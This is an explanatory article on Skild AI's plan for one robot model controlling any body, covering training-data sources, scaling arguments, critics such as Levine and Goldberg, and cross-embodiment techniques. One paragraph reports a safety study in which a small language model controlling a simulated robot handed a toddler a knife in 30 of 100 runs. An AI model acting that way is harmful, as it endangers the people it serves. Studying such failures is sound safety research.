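# Skild AI's single robot brain for any body, and how robots learn from human video

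## What Skild AI proposed in January 2026

Skild AI is a robotics software company trying to build one AI model that can control any robot at any task. Deepak Pathak, its chief executive, and Abhinav Gupta, its president, left professorships at Carnegie Mellon University to start it in 2023, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. On 14 January 2026, Skild announced in *Announcing Series C* (2026) that it had raised $1.4 billion at a valuation of over $14 billion, with SoftBank as lead investor. The valuation had more than tripled in seven months, according to Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026). Skild said it would spend the money on scaling up its training data, and its whole plan depends on where a robot's training data can come from.

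Most robot software fits one machine and one job. Engineers who program an arm to weld car doors start nearly from scratch when they want a different arm to fold towels. Skild wants to replace such software with a foundation model, a large neural network trained once on very broad data and then adapted to many uses, like the language models behind chatbots. It calls the model the Skild Brain and describes it as "omni-bodied", its own word for a model meant to control any robot body, including ones it wasn't trained on.

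### A robot arm makes tea

Skild AI's *Learning by watching human videos* (2026), a post from two days before the funding news, uses tea-making to explain the idea. So the example here is a robot arm on a kitchen counter, with a kettle, a mug and a tea bag within reach.

The arm is a chain of rigid links with a motor at each joint. At the end of the chain is the end effector, the part that touches things. This arm has a two-fingered gripper, but another robot might have a suction cup or a hand. A body's degrees of freedom are the independent numbers needed to specify its pose. A mug held in the air has six, three for position and three for orientation, so an arm needs at least six joints to put the mug anywhere nearby at any tilt. Many arms have seven, and the extra joint lets the arm hold the mug in the same position and orientation with its elbow high or low. The pose of a seven-joint arm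 is a list of seven joint angles, plus one number for how far the gripper is open.

Joint angles describe where the arm is. Torque is the turning force at a joint, measured in newton-metres. If the kettle has a mass of 1 kilogram when empty and hangs 0.6 metres out from the shoulder joint, it adds about 1 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 6 newton-metres to the load from the arm's own weight. A litre of water doubles the kettle's load to about 12 newton-metres, although the joint angles have not changed and a photograph would look the same. Some robots accept target angles and use a built-in controller to work out the torques, while others take torques directly.

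A robot's embodiment is its particular body, including its joints, links, motors, gripper and sensors. An arm with longer links has a different embodiment, and so does a four-legged robot. The difference matters even between two similar arms, because the seven joint angles that put one gripper on the kettle handle would put a longer arm's gripper past it.

What turns sensing into movement is the policy, the trained network at the centre of all this. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field, write it in the usual notation as

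π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ = [Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ]

At time *t* the network receives the camera images Iₜ, the instruction ℓₜ ("make a cup of tea") and the state of the robot's own body qₜ, such as its joint angles, which roboticists call proprioception. The output Aₜ is a chunk of the next *H* actions, and π gives the probability of each possible chunk. If the arm takes 50 commands a second, a chunk with *H* = 50 covers one second of motion. Predicting a chunk at a time reduces compounding error. This happens when a small miss puts the gripper in a position slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors grow over a few steps until the robot fails at the task.

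A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions. Engineers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text what a kettle looks like, and training it further to produce movements. Google introduced the term with RT-2 in 2023. According to Kadam and Parsa, most recent VLAs have between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

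Skild AI sets itself apart from this line of work. In *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025), it complained that many developers take a vision-language model, add less than 1 percent of real robot data, and call the result a robotics foundation model. Skild argues that such a model has plenty of information about what things are but almost none about how to move them. The Skild Brain has two layers. A slow policy chooses manipulation and navigation actions, and a fast policy translates them into joint angles and motor torques. With the kettle, the slow policy might call for the gripper to close on the handle, and the fast policy would work out, many times a second, what each of the seven joints has to do.

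### How such a policy learns

The most direct way to teach the arm is teleoperation. A person steers it through the job, using hand controllers or a second arm that the first one mirrors, while a computer continuously records the images, joint angles and commands. The network then learns to produce the operator's commands when it receives similar images and joint angles. This data is already in the form a policy needs, but it accumulates no faster than people can operate robots.

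In simulation, a physics program replaces the kitchen and computes how a virtual arm, kettle and mug would move. The policy can learn there by trial and error, receiving a reward each time the water ends up in the mug (reinforcement learning), and thousands of virtual arms can practise at once without breaking anything. Virtual friction never quite matches real friction, so engineers often use domain randomization, varying masses, friction, motor strength and other properties from run to run in the hope that a policy that works across the whole range will also work in the real kitchen.

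Another source of data is video of people. Plenty of it shows someone making tea, and some is egocentric, meaning it was filmed with a camera worn on the head, so the hands and kettle appear roughly as the tea-maker saw them. Skild acknowledges that video leaves out forces, torques and touch. A full kettle and an empty one look alike, for example. The video also shows a human hand with five soft fingers, whereas the robot arm on the counter has a gripper with two hard ones. This is part of the embodiment gap, the differences in shape, movement and sensing that stop one body from directly copying another's actions.

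Developers usually train the network in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large mix of data from many tasks and often many robots. Training one policy on data from several different bodies is called cross-embodiment training. The second stage, post-training, fits the model to a given robot or job. The tea-making arm's policy might be pretrained on hundreds of kitchen chores done by twenty kinds of robot, then post-trained on a few hundred recordings of this arm with this kettle. Post-training typically uses less data, and the quality of that data tends to matter more than the quantity, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025).

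Both stages change the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and alters behaviour through the model's input or memory, much as a chatbot will follow a format after a user pastes in two examples of it. For the arm, that input could be a video of a person making tea. S1, the model presented in Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (August 2026), works this way. The input could also be a record of the robot's own recent attempts. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) gives an example. Skild's engineers stood a four-legged robot upright and switched on the model, and the robot fell over. They put the record of that trial into the model's input and tried again, and the robot kept its balance on the third try, with no retraining between tries.

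### The two January posts

In the funding announcement, Skild AI wrote that its model can control any robot "without prior knowledge of its body form". The company listed quadrupeds (robots with four legs), humanoids, tabletop arms and mobile manipulators (arms on a moving base), and tasks from loading a dishwasher and making an egg to crossing slippery ground. It also said the Skild Brain will operate any machine that can move. A day later, the version of this promise in The Robot Report's *Skild AI raises $1.4B to build ‘omni-bodied’ robot brain* (2026) included the word "eventually".

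"Without prior knowledge" could mean that nobody tells the model which body it is controlling, although it trained on that body, or that the body was missing from training altogether, which researchers call a zero-shot test. Skild means the second, at least for locomotion. In September 2025 it described training a model on 100,000 simulated robots and then trying it on robots kept out of that set. The research paper behind this work, *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), also concerns legged and wheeled robots that the policy had not encountered before. Skild uses the same point to distinguish its term "omni-bodied", for a model that controls all bodies, from the older "cross-embodied", which it applies to models that control a few.

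The announcement lists four sources of training data. Pretraining uses simulation, with what Skild calls trillions of synthetic experiences, and billions of internet videos of human action. Post-training uses data from teleoperation and real deployments.

In its January plan, Skild chose to keep teleoperation, the richest and most expensive recordings, for the later stage of training. By contrast, pretraining for π0, a well-known VLA from Physical Intelligence, used about 10,000 hours of teleoperated robot data, by Kadam and Parsa's count. Skild AI's later *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026) listed teleoperation under pretraining, along with human videos, simulation and "gloves" (presumably gloves with sensors that record the wearer's hand), and described post-training as reinforcement learning, in deployment or in simulation.

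In the more specific of the two posts, dated 12 January, Skild AI wrote that it fine-tunes its model to perform new skills from video demonstrations plus less than one hour of robot data. Fine-tuning is a form of post-training and changes the model's weights, so in January the company was not yet claiming to teach the model a manipulation task just by showing it a video. In the kitchen example, someone films tea being made, an operator drives the arm for under an hour, and a short round of training on both kinds of data produces a tea-making policy. Skild credits this to omni-bodied learning. It reasons that people are one more kind of body, so a model that has had to work across many robot bodies should be able to treat a human demonstration as data from another.

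Deployment is the last step in the plan and is supposed to keep the model improving. Robots already working for customers send back data that improves the shared model, and every robot that runs the model gets the improvement, whatever its shape. Skild calls this its data flywheel.

### Six premises

Skild's argument comes to six premises, assembled here from its January posts and the 2025 posts they build on. Skild has not set them out as a numbered list.

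1. **A general robot model needs action data at the scale of trillions of examples.** Action data records how a body moved, or at least shows it, as opposed to text and pictures about what things are. Skild AI set the bar at trillions in July 2025, and in a footnote spoke of 100 trillion trajectories, a trajectory being the record of one attempt at something from start to finish. In January 2026 the yardstick was the trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) that a language model trains on. A trajectory and a token are very different amounts of data, so the two figures agree only loosely.

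2. **Real robots cannot supply it.** Teleoperation runs in real time, and only where somebody has already put a robot.

3. **Simulation and human video can.** Computers can generate simulated practice in bulk, and people have already filmed themselves doing most of what anyone would want a robot to do.

4. **A model can bridge the gap between human and robot bodies.** It has to get from the sight of a hand lifting a kettle to joint angles and torques for an arm that has no such hand, and to fill in forces that the camera never recorded.

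5. **Training on enough different bodies yields control of bodies that were not in the training.** Skild's explanation is that a network with one body to control can memorize a solution for it, while a network with 100,000 bodies to control cannot, and has to find a strategy that adapts.

6. **Deployments supply the rest.** Whatever simulation and video leave out, robots at work will collect, and each one will improve the model for all the others.

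These can fail separately. If a good general policy needs far fewer than trillions of examples, teleoperation might be able to supply them, and the argument for simulation and video becomes one about cost. If human and robot bodies prove too different for much to transfer, the billions of videos will be of little use for learning movements, and pretraining will have to rely almost entirely on simulation. Control of unseen bodies could still work in that case, since Skild got its results on walking robots by training in simulation. The flywheel depends on deployed robots working well enough that customers keep using them, because only then can they send back useful data in any quantity.

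## Why Skild says robots lack training data

The first three of those premises form one argument, which rests on two objections to teleoperation. The first is that an hour of operating a robot yields only an hour of data. The second, which is stronger, is that the recordings lack diversity because they come mostly from laboratories.

### How long would it take?

In a July 2025 footnote, Skild AI wrote that collecting 100 trillion trajectories would take years even if everyone on earth collected data. It didn't show its calculation. 100 trillion trajectories split among 8 billion people is 12,500 each. If a trajectory lasts 30 seconds, roughly the time it takes to pick up a kettle and pour, each person would have to record for 104 hours, which is less than three weeks of full-time work. The average trajectory would have to last about 19 minutes to fill two years of full-time work. The footnote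 is therefore wrong for short tasks, although there aren't eight billion robots for people to use.

A more realistic workforce of 10,000 operators, each recording for 2,000 hours a year, would produce 20 million hours of data annually, or 2.4 billion 30-second trajectories.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, has proposed a different target from Skild's. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of data. In August 2026, Skild AI published a study of how its S1 model improves as the training data grows from 1,000 to 100,000 hours, which is far less than Goldberg's 100,000 years.

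| Target | Hours of recording | Time for 10,000 operators |
|---|---|---|
| Top of Skild's S1 study | 100,000 | 2 days |
| 1 billion trajectories of 30 seconds | 8.3 million | 5 months |
| Goldberg's 100,000 years | 876 million | 44 years |
| 1 trillion trajectories of 30 seconds | 8.3 billion | 420 years |
| 100 trillion trajectories of 30 seconds | 833 billion | 42,000 years |

Hiring ten times as many operators divides the last column by ten, and making the trajectories ten times longer multiplies three of the rows by ten. The choice of target matters far more, because it moves the answer from days to tens of thousands of years. Skild's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the word "trillions", which it bases on its team's decade of experience and a comparison with language models. It has not published a measurement of how much data a robot policy needs.

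The S1 study is the closest thing to one. After training on 100,000 hours of data, its model completed about two-thirds of the steps in tasks it had never trained on. Those hours equal 12 million half-minute trajectories, which fifty full-time operators could record in a year. More data would presumably help with the third of the steps that still failed, but the study gives no reason to think that data becomes useful only in the trillions.

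Skild AI called it mathematically unfeasible for teleoperation to reach its January yardstick, the trillions of tokens used to train a language model, even with a global workforce driving robots around the clock. The claim is hard to defend. If each number in a command counts as one token, a seven-jointed arm with a gripper that receives 50 commands a second generates 400 tokens a second. At that rate, 10,000 operators working 2,000 hours each would generate about 29 trillion tokens a year. This count overstates the robot data, because an arm's movement barely changes from one fiftieth of a second to the next, whereas each word of a book adds something, so tokens are a poor measure of the shortage.

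Internet video falls short of 100 trillion too. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. That would make 37 billion 30-second clips, many of which don't show hands at work. Only simulation can generate trillions of trajectories, so if Skild means its number literally, the third premise depends on simulation for quantity, and video can only add variety.

### What each source is good for

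By August 2026, Skild was comparing data sources more carefully. In its S1 post, Skild grades them on how closely the data resembles the robot that will do the work (hardware proximity), how many tasks, scenes and behaviours it covers (diversity), and how cheaply a company can collect more (scalability).

| Source | Hardware proximity | Diversity | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
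| Hand-held grippers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Egocentric video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

The grippers in the second row, known as UMI devices, are robot-like claws with a camera attached. A person carries one around and uses it like a pair of tongs, while the camera records the two-fingered gripper touching real objects, as a robot's own camera would. Because no robot is needed, the operator can record in a bakery or a stranger's kitchen. However, the recording doesn't show the arm, and a person's arm can put the gripper in places that a robot's arm can't reach.

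These are Skild's judgements, with no measurements behind them. The post rates simulation low on diversity, but *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model* (Wessling, 2026) paraphrases Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, as describing it at the end of the same month as scalable and very diverse. Both descriptions can be true if they refer to different kinds of diversity. A simulator can vary the robot's body, the friction and the position of every object with little effort, which is why Skild could train a walking policy on 100,000 simulated robots. But someone has to build each new chore. Making tea, for example, requires a virtual kettle, a tea bag that sags when wet, and a way of scoring the result. Varied bodies and ground may be all that a walking policy needs, but a trillion simulated experiences of housework could be variations on a few hundred tasks.

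The same comparison explains why Skild AI had moved teleoperation data into pretraining by September, after reserving it for post-training in January. In its August post, Skild called betting on a single data source short-sighted and said it was scaling up all of them. Pathak told Wessling there was "no golden path." Human videos are diverse but very different from robot data, he said, so Skild combines them with data from gloves or teleoperation.

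The change is a concession, but its size is unknown because Skild has not broken down S1's training hours by source. Teleoperated data could be a token share or could account for most of the model's performance. Pathak mentioned "millions of hours" of data in total. Each million hours is 120 million half-minute trajectories, so his total is again far short of a trillion, unless it leaves out the simulated practice.

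### The case for the real thing

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argued against substitutes for real robot data in a 2025 essay, *Sporks of AGI*. Researchers use simulation, human video and hand-held grippers because real robot data is hard to get. Levine compared these substitutes to a spork, which serves as both a spoon and a fork but isn't very good as either.

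Levine argues that every substitute for real robot data needs a person to design how it corresponds to the real robot. Somebody decides how the simulator treats friction, or which human fingers stand for the two halves of a gripper. The robot can learn from the substitute only behaviour that works in both settings and looks the same to the model in both. As models improve, they get better at telling the settings apart, so the useful overlap shrinks. Engineers can hide the differences, for instance by masking the human hand in every frame, but this removes the kind of detail that large models are good at using. Levine would keep the substitutes as a supplement to real robot data, much as someone who already plays tennis can learn from watching professionals on television because they can relate what they see to their own experience of holding a racket.

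One reader of Levine's essay replied that enough domain randomization might keep a model from relying on any of the differences, and asked for an experiment showing that performance falls as the share of synthetic data rises. Levine and Skild agree that substitutes contain something useful, but they disagree about whether a model can get its basic understanding of physical action from them, and the experiment would bear directly on that question.

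Levine has since gone further and denied that the real data is out of reach. In a May 2026 interview with Heater (2026), *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI*, he said such data is "not actually that costly". He argued that collecting it is an industrial job, no harder than building a house or a bridge, and that it looks impossible to academics because it takes money and a kind of work that researchers don't enjoy. It also gets easier, and once a million robots are working, the difficulty is deciding which data to throw out. A million robots that each record 2,000 hours a year would pass Goldberg's 100,000 years in under six months, but would need about 400 years to reach Skild's 100 trillion trajectories.

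Arms and wages for 10,000 robot operators would cost about $450 million in the first year. *FACTR 2* (Liu et al., 2026) gives the price of the Piper, a low-cost robot arm, as $2,500, so two arms for each operator would cost $50 million. Wages at an assumed $20 an hour would add $400 million a year. Skild says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar it spends on collecting data. At that ratio, the first year would cost $1.8 billion, more than Skild raised in its January funding round. Without the quality control, the same round would pay for about three years. So Levine is right that this is an ordinary industrial expense, but as Skild says, one start-up couldn't pay it for long at the quality Skild wants.

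Teleoperated demonstrations have also gone further than some experts expected. In autumn 2025 Benjie Holson, a former colleague of Levine's, published a list of chores he thought would be hard for current robots, such as washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Levine told Heater that Physical Intelligence solved almost all of them by collecting a little specialized data, with no new research. Holson had assumed that spreading peanut butter and inserting a key required a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026), he conceded that cameras and more demonstrations had been enough. This also helps Skild's case a little, since human video doesn't record forces and the robots did both tasks without measuring them.

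### Half a million hours without a robot

Generalist AI, another start-up, agrees with Skild that teleoperation is too slow for pretraining, but it also does without simulation and internet video. It sends out low-cost wearable devices that record people's hands as they work in homes, warehouses and factories. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), the company reported having 270,000 hours of this data and adding more than 10,000 hours a week, and claimed in a heading that robotics is no longer limited by data. At 10,000 hours a week, closing Goldberg's 100,000-year gap would take about 1,700 years, if an hour of hand recordings is as useful as an hour of robot data.

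More important than the total is what Generalist found when it varied it. The company pretrained models on different amounts of data, post-trained them on 16 sets of tasks, and measured how badly each predicted the next action. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D꜀ / D)^α

Here D is the number of pretraining trajectories, L is the error on the new task after post-training, and D꜀ and α are constants fitted for each task. If α were 0.1, each tenfold increase in data would cut the error by about a fifth. The curve has no threshold, at a trillion or anywhere else, where a model has enough data. A company can use it to estimate how much the next tenfold increase will reduce the error and decide whether to pay for it. Generalist used it to predict performance on handling clothes at a billion trajectories. The company also found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than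 volume, which supports Skild's second objection to teleoperation and weakens its first.

In April 2026, Generalist published *GEN-1*, which reports results for its next model. The model was pretrained on half a million hours of data, still with none from robots. With about one hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 averaged 99 percent success at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The older GEN-0 averaged 64 percent, and a version with no pretraining averaged 19 percent. The rise from 19 to 64 percent is clearer evidence for pretraining than the rise from 64 to 99, because GEN-1 also added reinforcement learning and other improvements along with more data. Generalist calls these tasks simple and says its success rates on others it has tried are below 99 percent.

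These results count against the strong form of Levine's position. Wearable devices are a substitute by his definition, yet a model pretrained only on data from them needed just an hour with a robot to become very reliable at a few jobs. Success on real robots also rose as Generalist added more of this data. But Generalist didn't compare its recordings with an equal amount of robot data, so Levine could still be right that robot data would have improved the models more. The results also only partly support Skild's case, because Generalist paid people to record themselves with special equipment and didn't use the free video already on the internet.

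### Engineering first

Goldberg doubts both of the sources on which Skild originally proposed to pretrain. Simulation works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, he wrote, but it is notoriously unreliable for manipulation, where the outcome depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. As for video, recovering the exact three-dimensional motion of fingers from a flat image is a problem he doesn't expect anyone to solve in the foreseeable future. (Whether a policy needs the exact motion is a question for the work on human video.)

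Goldberg's alternative is to get robots into paying work as soon as possible, using whatever methods make them reliable. In what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, separate modules handle perception, motion planning and control using geometry and physics, and engineers can test and repair them one at a time. Learned models handle the parts they do well. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels this way. They drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps out. In four years they sorted more than 100 million parcels and recorded about 190,000 hours (22 years) of data, nearly twenty times what Physical Intelligence used to pretrain π0.

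All of that data is about parcels. Goldberg acknowledges that a general model needs variety, and proposes expanding into related skills, as Ambi did when it went from sorting parcels to stacking them. Nobody knows how many such steps it would take to get from stacking parcels to making tea. He accepts that learned models will win eventually and disputes only how soon. He was still making the same argument in January 2026, in the interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

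Each of these people recommends the data his own company is best placed to collect. So does Skild, whose founders became known for their work with simulation and video.

### "A VLM in disguise"

In July 2025, Skild criticized competitors who build on a vision-language model (VLM). It wrote that such a model can identify an unfamiliar object but lacks physical common sense, because it holds no information about actions. Skild compared these models to a Potemkin village.

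General-purpose language models have had some success at controlling a simulated robot, which is evidence against that claim. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model had five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor.

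So the charge is too strong. These models work as coding agents that look at the scene and write programs to move the robot. They were trained on a great deal of geometry, physics and robotics code, and can calculate a movement they have never performed. In effect, they produce Goldberg's old-fashioned engineering on demand, which is a way to control robots without trillions of action examples.

The failures in the same test support Skild's argument better. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got five dishes into the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. A test on another simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum, had a similar outcome in October. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！* that four leading language models beat dedicated robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all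 four lost to a dedicated policy at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one scene, which came close to the problem Skild describes, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it clumsily, and lifted it properly only after a hint to take it by the handles.

Language models are also slow at controlling robots. The September version of Astra briefly topped a robot-control benchmark, ahead of π0.5, a successor to π0, by specifying gripper positions directly, but it had to stop for seconds at a time to think (Williams, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. In the same analysis, language models rank first and second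 overall, ahead of every dedicated robot policy.

Among the 21 language models rated by Playground, which ranks robot policies, skill at coding mostly predicts skill with robots, but Astra and Fable 5.2 do far better than their coding scores predict. Playground suspects that the laboratories have been training these two models specifically for robot use, though public results can't confirm it. If so, part of their success comes from action data, and Skild could fairly say that they were trained on the kind of data it says is missing. The older models, which follow the coding trend, would then be a better test of what text and images alone can do. They could also control robots, but less well.

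A model that can say what the right action is may still not take it when controlling a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude models in everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved safely in the written hypotheticals. In the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Skild assumed in 2025 that these models at least had semantic understanding, but even that doesn't reliably carry over to a robot's actions.

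### What pretraining is for

All of this assumes that a large pretrained model is worth having. But Skild wrote in the S1 post that a policy trained from scratch can match the peak performance of a foundation model post-trained on the same task, when the data is plentiful and covers the task densely. It cited *FACTR 2*, by Oh and colleagues, including Pathak.

The main experiments in that paper are about force. A robot's motor currents give the total torque τₘ at each joint. Oh and colleagues trained a small network on ten minutes of an arm moving freely to predict τ_f, the torque the arm needs when it touches nothing. The remaining torque, τ_ext = τₘ − τ_f, must come from contact. They then collected 250 teleoperated demonstrations for each of five fiddly tasks, including assembling Lego and screwing on caps, and used the estimated forces to find the moments of contact. Training more often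 on those moments and the second before them, with the same demonstrations, raised progress on the tasks by over 17 percent compared with earlier force-aware methods. The part of each policy that outputs actions started from random weights, so 250 demonstrations per task were enough for good performance without pretraining in how to move. The experiments compare such policies with one another, and the comparison with a foundation model comes from Skild's account of the work.

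But the claim fits the other evidence. Generalist's model without pretraining scored 19 percent when it had about an hour of robot data, so pretraining matters a lot when task data is scarce. In Skild's tests, a policy post-trained on 2,000 demonstrations of a new task reached 86 percent, while S1 reached 66 percent from a single video. Pretraining seems to reduce the amount of data a robot needs for a new task, but to do much less to improve how well it can eventually perform that task.

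A factory that wants one arm to insert one part for five years can pay for the demonstrations once, and has little need for a general brain. A household robot meets new objects and chores every day. Skild says a moderately complex task takes tens or hundreds of hours of demonstrations, and nobody will record that much for every chore. Skild concludes that the main purpose of pretraining, and perhaps the only one, is to let a robot learn a new task from one or a few examples. A company can already collect enough data for almost any single task it cares about, but it can't do so for every task in advance. Trillions of trajectories would ease this shortage only if they covered enough different tasks.

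## How one network can control many different bodies

Robot data is scarcer than it looks because each recording comes from one particular body. A company with 10,000 hours from one kind of arm and 10,000 hours from another has 20,000 hours of useful data only if a single network can learn from both, which is called cross-embodiment training. Skild's promise of one brain for any robot goes well beyond this. People in the field use similar words for four claims of very different strength.

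| Claim | What it would mean for the tea-making arm |
|---|---|
| Same design | Engineers use one type of network for the arm and for a humanoid, but train a separate copy for each. |
| Same weights | One trained network runs both robots, after training on data from both. |
| Unseen robot | The network runs a new make of arm, after training only on other arms. |
| Any machine | The network runs whatever somebody connects it to, including kinds of machine that were missing from its training. |

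The term "omni-bodied" is a claim that the model can control any machine. In its January announcement, Skild promised control of any machine that can move. NVIDIA, whose simulator Skild uses, describes the Skild Brain in its customer story *Skild AI* as able to control "any robot, even without knowing its exact body". But the same page ends by saying that Skild is still working towards a single brain for all robots.

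In its July 2025 post, Skild AI also wrote that it fine-tunes and distills its model for deployment. Distilling means training a second network, usually a smaller one, to copy the first. A customer's robot arm and a customer's humanoid may therefore run different weights derived from the same model. The product could still be good, but the claim that the same weights control different bodies may not hold for deployed robots.

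Much of the best evidence is about transferring a skill between two robots that the network already controls, which the table leaves out. If the training data shows one robot folding shirts and another only packing bags, the second might still be able to fold a shirt. This is a strong form of the same-weights claim, but both robots are in the training data, so it doesn't show that the network can control a robot it has never seen.

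### Making the outputs fit

A network's last layer normally has a fixed number of outputs, but different robots need different numbers of them. The tea-making arm needs eight numbers per step, while a humanoid with 29 joints needs 29. The same output can also mean different things, so the fourth number might bend an elbow on the arm and a knee on the humanoid. The inputs cause similar problems, because the lists of joint angles differ in length and the cameras are in different places.

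The simplest remedy is a padded superset, a list with a slot for every kind of joint that any of the robots has. Suppose one robot is a small arm on a counter, with a shoulder, an elbow, a gripper and two 30-centimetre links. The other is a walking robot with a shoulder, an elbow, two 50-centimetre arm links, a fixed hook for a hand, a hip and a knee. Together they have five kinds of motorised joint, so the shared action vector has five slots.

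Both robots have to push a hand straight out, from 40 to 45 centimetres in front of the shoulder, while the walker stands still. Trigonometry gives the changes in the joint angles:

| | Shoulder | Elbow | Gripper | Hip | Knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter arm: action | 7° | 14° | 1 (closed) | 0 | 0 |
| Counter arm: mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walker: action | 3° | 6° | 0 | 0° | 0° |
| Walker: mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

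The walker's zeros under hip and knee are real commands to hold the leg still. The counter arm's zeros in the same slots are only padding. The mask, a second list of ones and zeros, records which slots exist on each robot, and the training error counts only those:

L = Σ mᵢ(âᵢ − aᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ

Here aᵢ is the recorded action in slot *i*, âᵢ is the network's output and mᵢ is the mask. If the network outputs (6, 15, 1, 20, −10) for the counter arm, the error with the mask is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.7. Without the mask it is about 100, and nearly all of it comes from a hip and a knee that the arm doesn't have. Real systems rescale the numbers first, so that degrees and gripper positions count about equally. When the robot moves, its software discards the padded outputs.

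Padding makes the vectors for different robots the same length, but the same joint angle can still move each robot by a different amount. A five-centimetre reach takes 14 degrees of elbow rotation on the short arm and 6 on the long one, so what the network learns about elbows from one robot is wrong for the other.

A common fix is to have the network output hand movements. "Five centimetres forward" is the same command for both robots, and each robot's software works out the joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics. *X-VLA* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes each arm's action with ten numbers: three for the gripper's position, six for its rotation and one for whether it is open or closed. Rotation could take fewer than six, but the shorter encodings jump at certain angles, which makes them hard for a network to learn.

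Hand poses don't specify what a humanoid's legs should do or where the elbow of a seven-joint arm should go, and a single open-or-closed number leaves most of a five-fingered hand's abilities unused. Hand poses may also matter less than one would expect. In *π0.7*, a paper from Physical Intelligence, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) compared joint commands with hand poses for moving tasks between robots and found no clear difference. They ran that comparison on the company's earlier models, then used joint commands for their main transfer experiments.

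### Telling the network which body it has

Even with a common action format, the right movement depends on the robot's body, which is why many designs give the network information about that body. Engineers can write a description, such as "seven-joint arm, two-fingered gripper, camera on the wrist", and add it to the instruction. They can also feed in the layout of the joints and links as numbers. A network can also infer the body from its recent commands and their results, as Skild's LocoFormer does with unfamiliar walking robots.

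More often, engineers give each robot its own input or output layers and share everything in between. The shared part can then learn what a kettle is and roughly how to approach it, while the arm's output layer produces eight numbers and the humanoid's produces 29. The drawback is that engineers have to train a new layer for each new robot. *X-DiffVLA* (May 2026) still describes this as the usual situation.

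Zheng and colleagues argue that separate output layers also come too late, since the rest of the network gets no help with differences in cameras or working habits. Their method, X-VLA, gives each source of data a "soft prompt", a short list of numbers that the network receives along with the images and the instruction. The numbers start out random, and training adjusts them until they encode useful information about that robot. In a comparison on seven hardware setups, training was more stable with soft prompts than with separate output layers, separate input layers or written descriptions.

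The learned prompts seem to capture something about the hardware. When Zheng and colleagues plotted them, the prompts for setups with different hardware formed separate clusters. The prompts for two setups with the same Franka arm, which differed only in which camera counted as the main one, were mixed together. A prompt learned on one single-arm robot also helped another robot early in training, but it limited how well that robot eventually did.

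X-VLA still has to train on each new robot. Engineers first adjust a new prompt while the rest of the network stays fixed, then train both together. Zheng and colleagues got 93 percent success on a standard simulated benchmark by adjusting only 9 million parameters, about 1 percent of the model. X-VLA therefore supports the claim that the same weights can control different robots, but only for the robots it was trained on, and it offers a quick way to adapt to others. Zheng and colleagues don't claim that it can control a robot it hasn't trained on.

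### Actions in words

In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of whether a model can handle objects with a robot it wasn't trained on. They noticed that robot training damages some of what a vision-language model already knows, because strings of joint or hand commands look nothing like the text it learned from. So they used a program with fixed templates to convert each chunk of recorded motion into a phrase such as "move forward 5 cm". The model learns to predict the phrase from the images and the instruction.

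Writing out phrases is too slow for controlling a robot, so LAP uses them only in training. A smaller network attached to the language model produces the hand movements, 25 times a second. During training, corrections to the smaller network don't flow back into the language model, which protects what it has learned.

Zha and colleagues then tried the model on three robots it hadn't trained on: a Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist camera, a six-joint YAM arm and a seven-joint Kinova. Each robot did two tasks, such as pulling a tissue from a box or pouring from a bowl, with 20 attempts at each. LAP succeeded in more than half of the attempts on average. The best comparison model shared LAP's network design and training data but represented actions differently, and it succeeded about half as often. Five openly available models, including X-VLA, had no successes.

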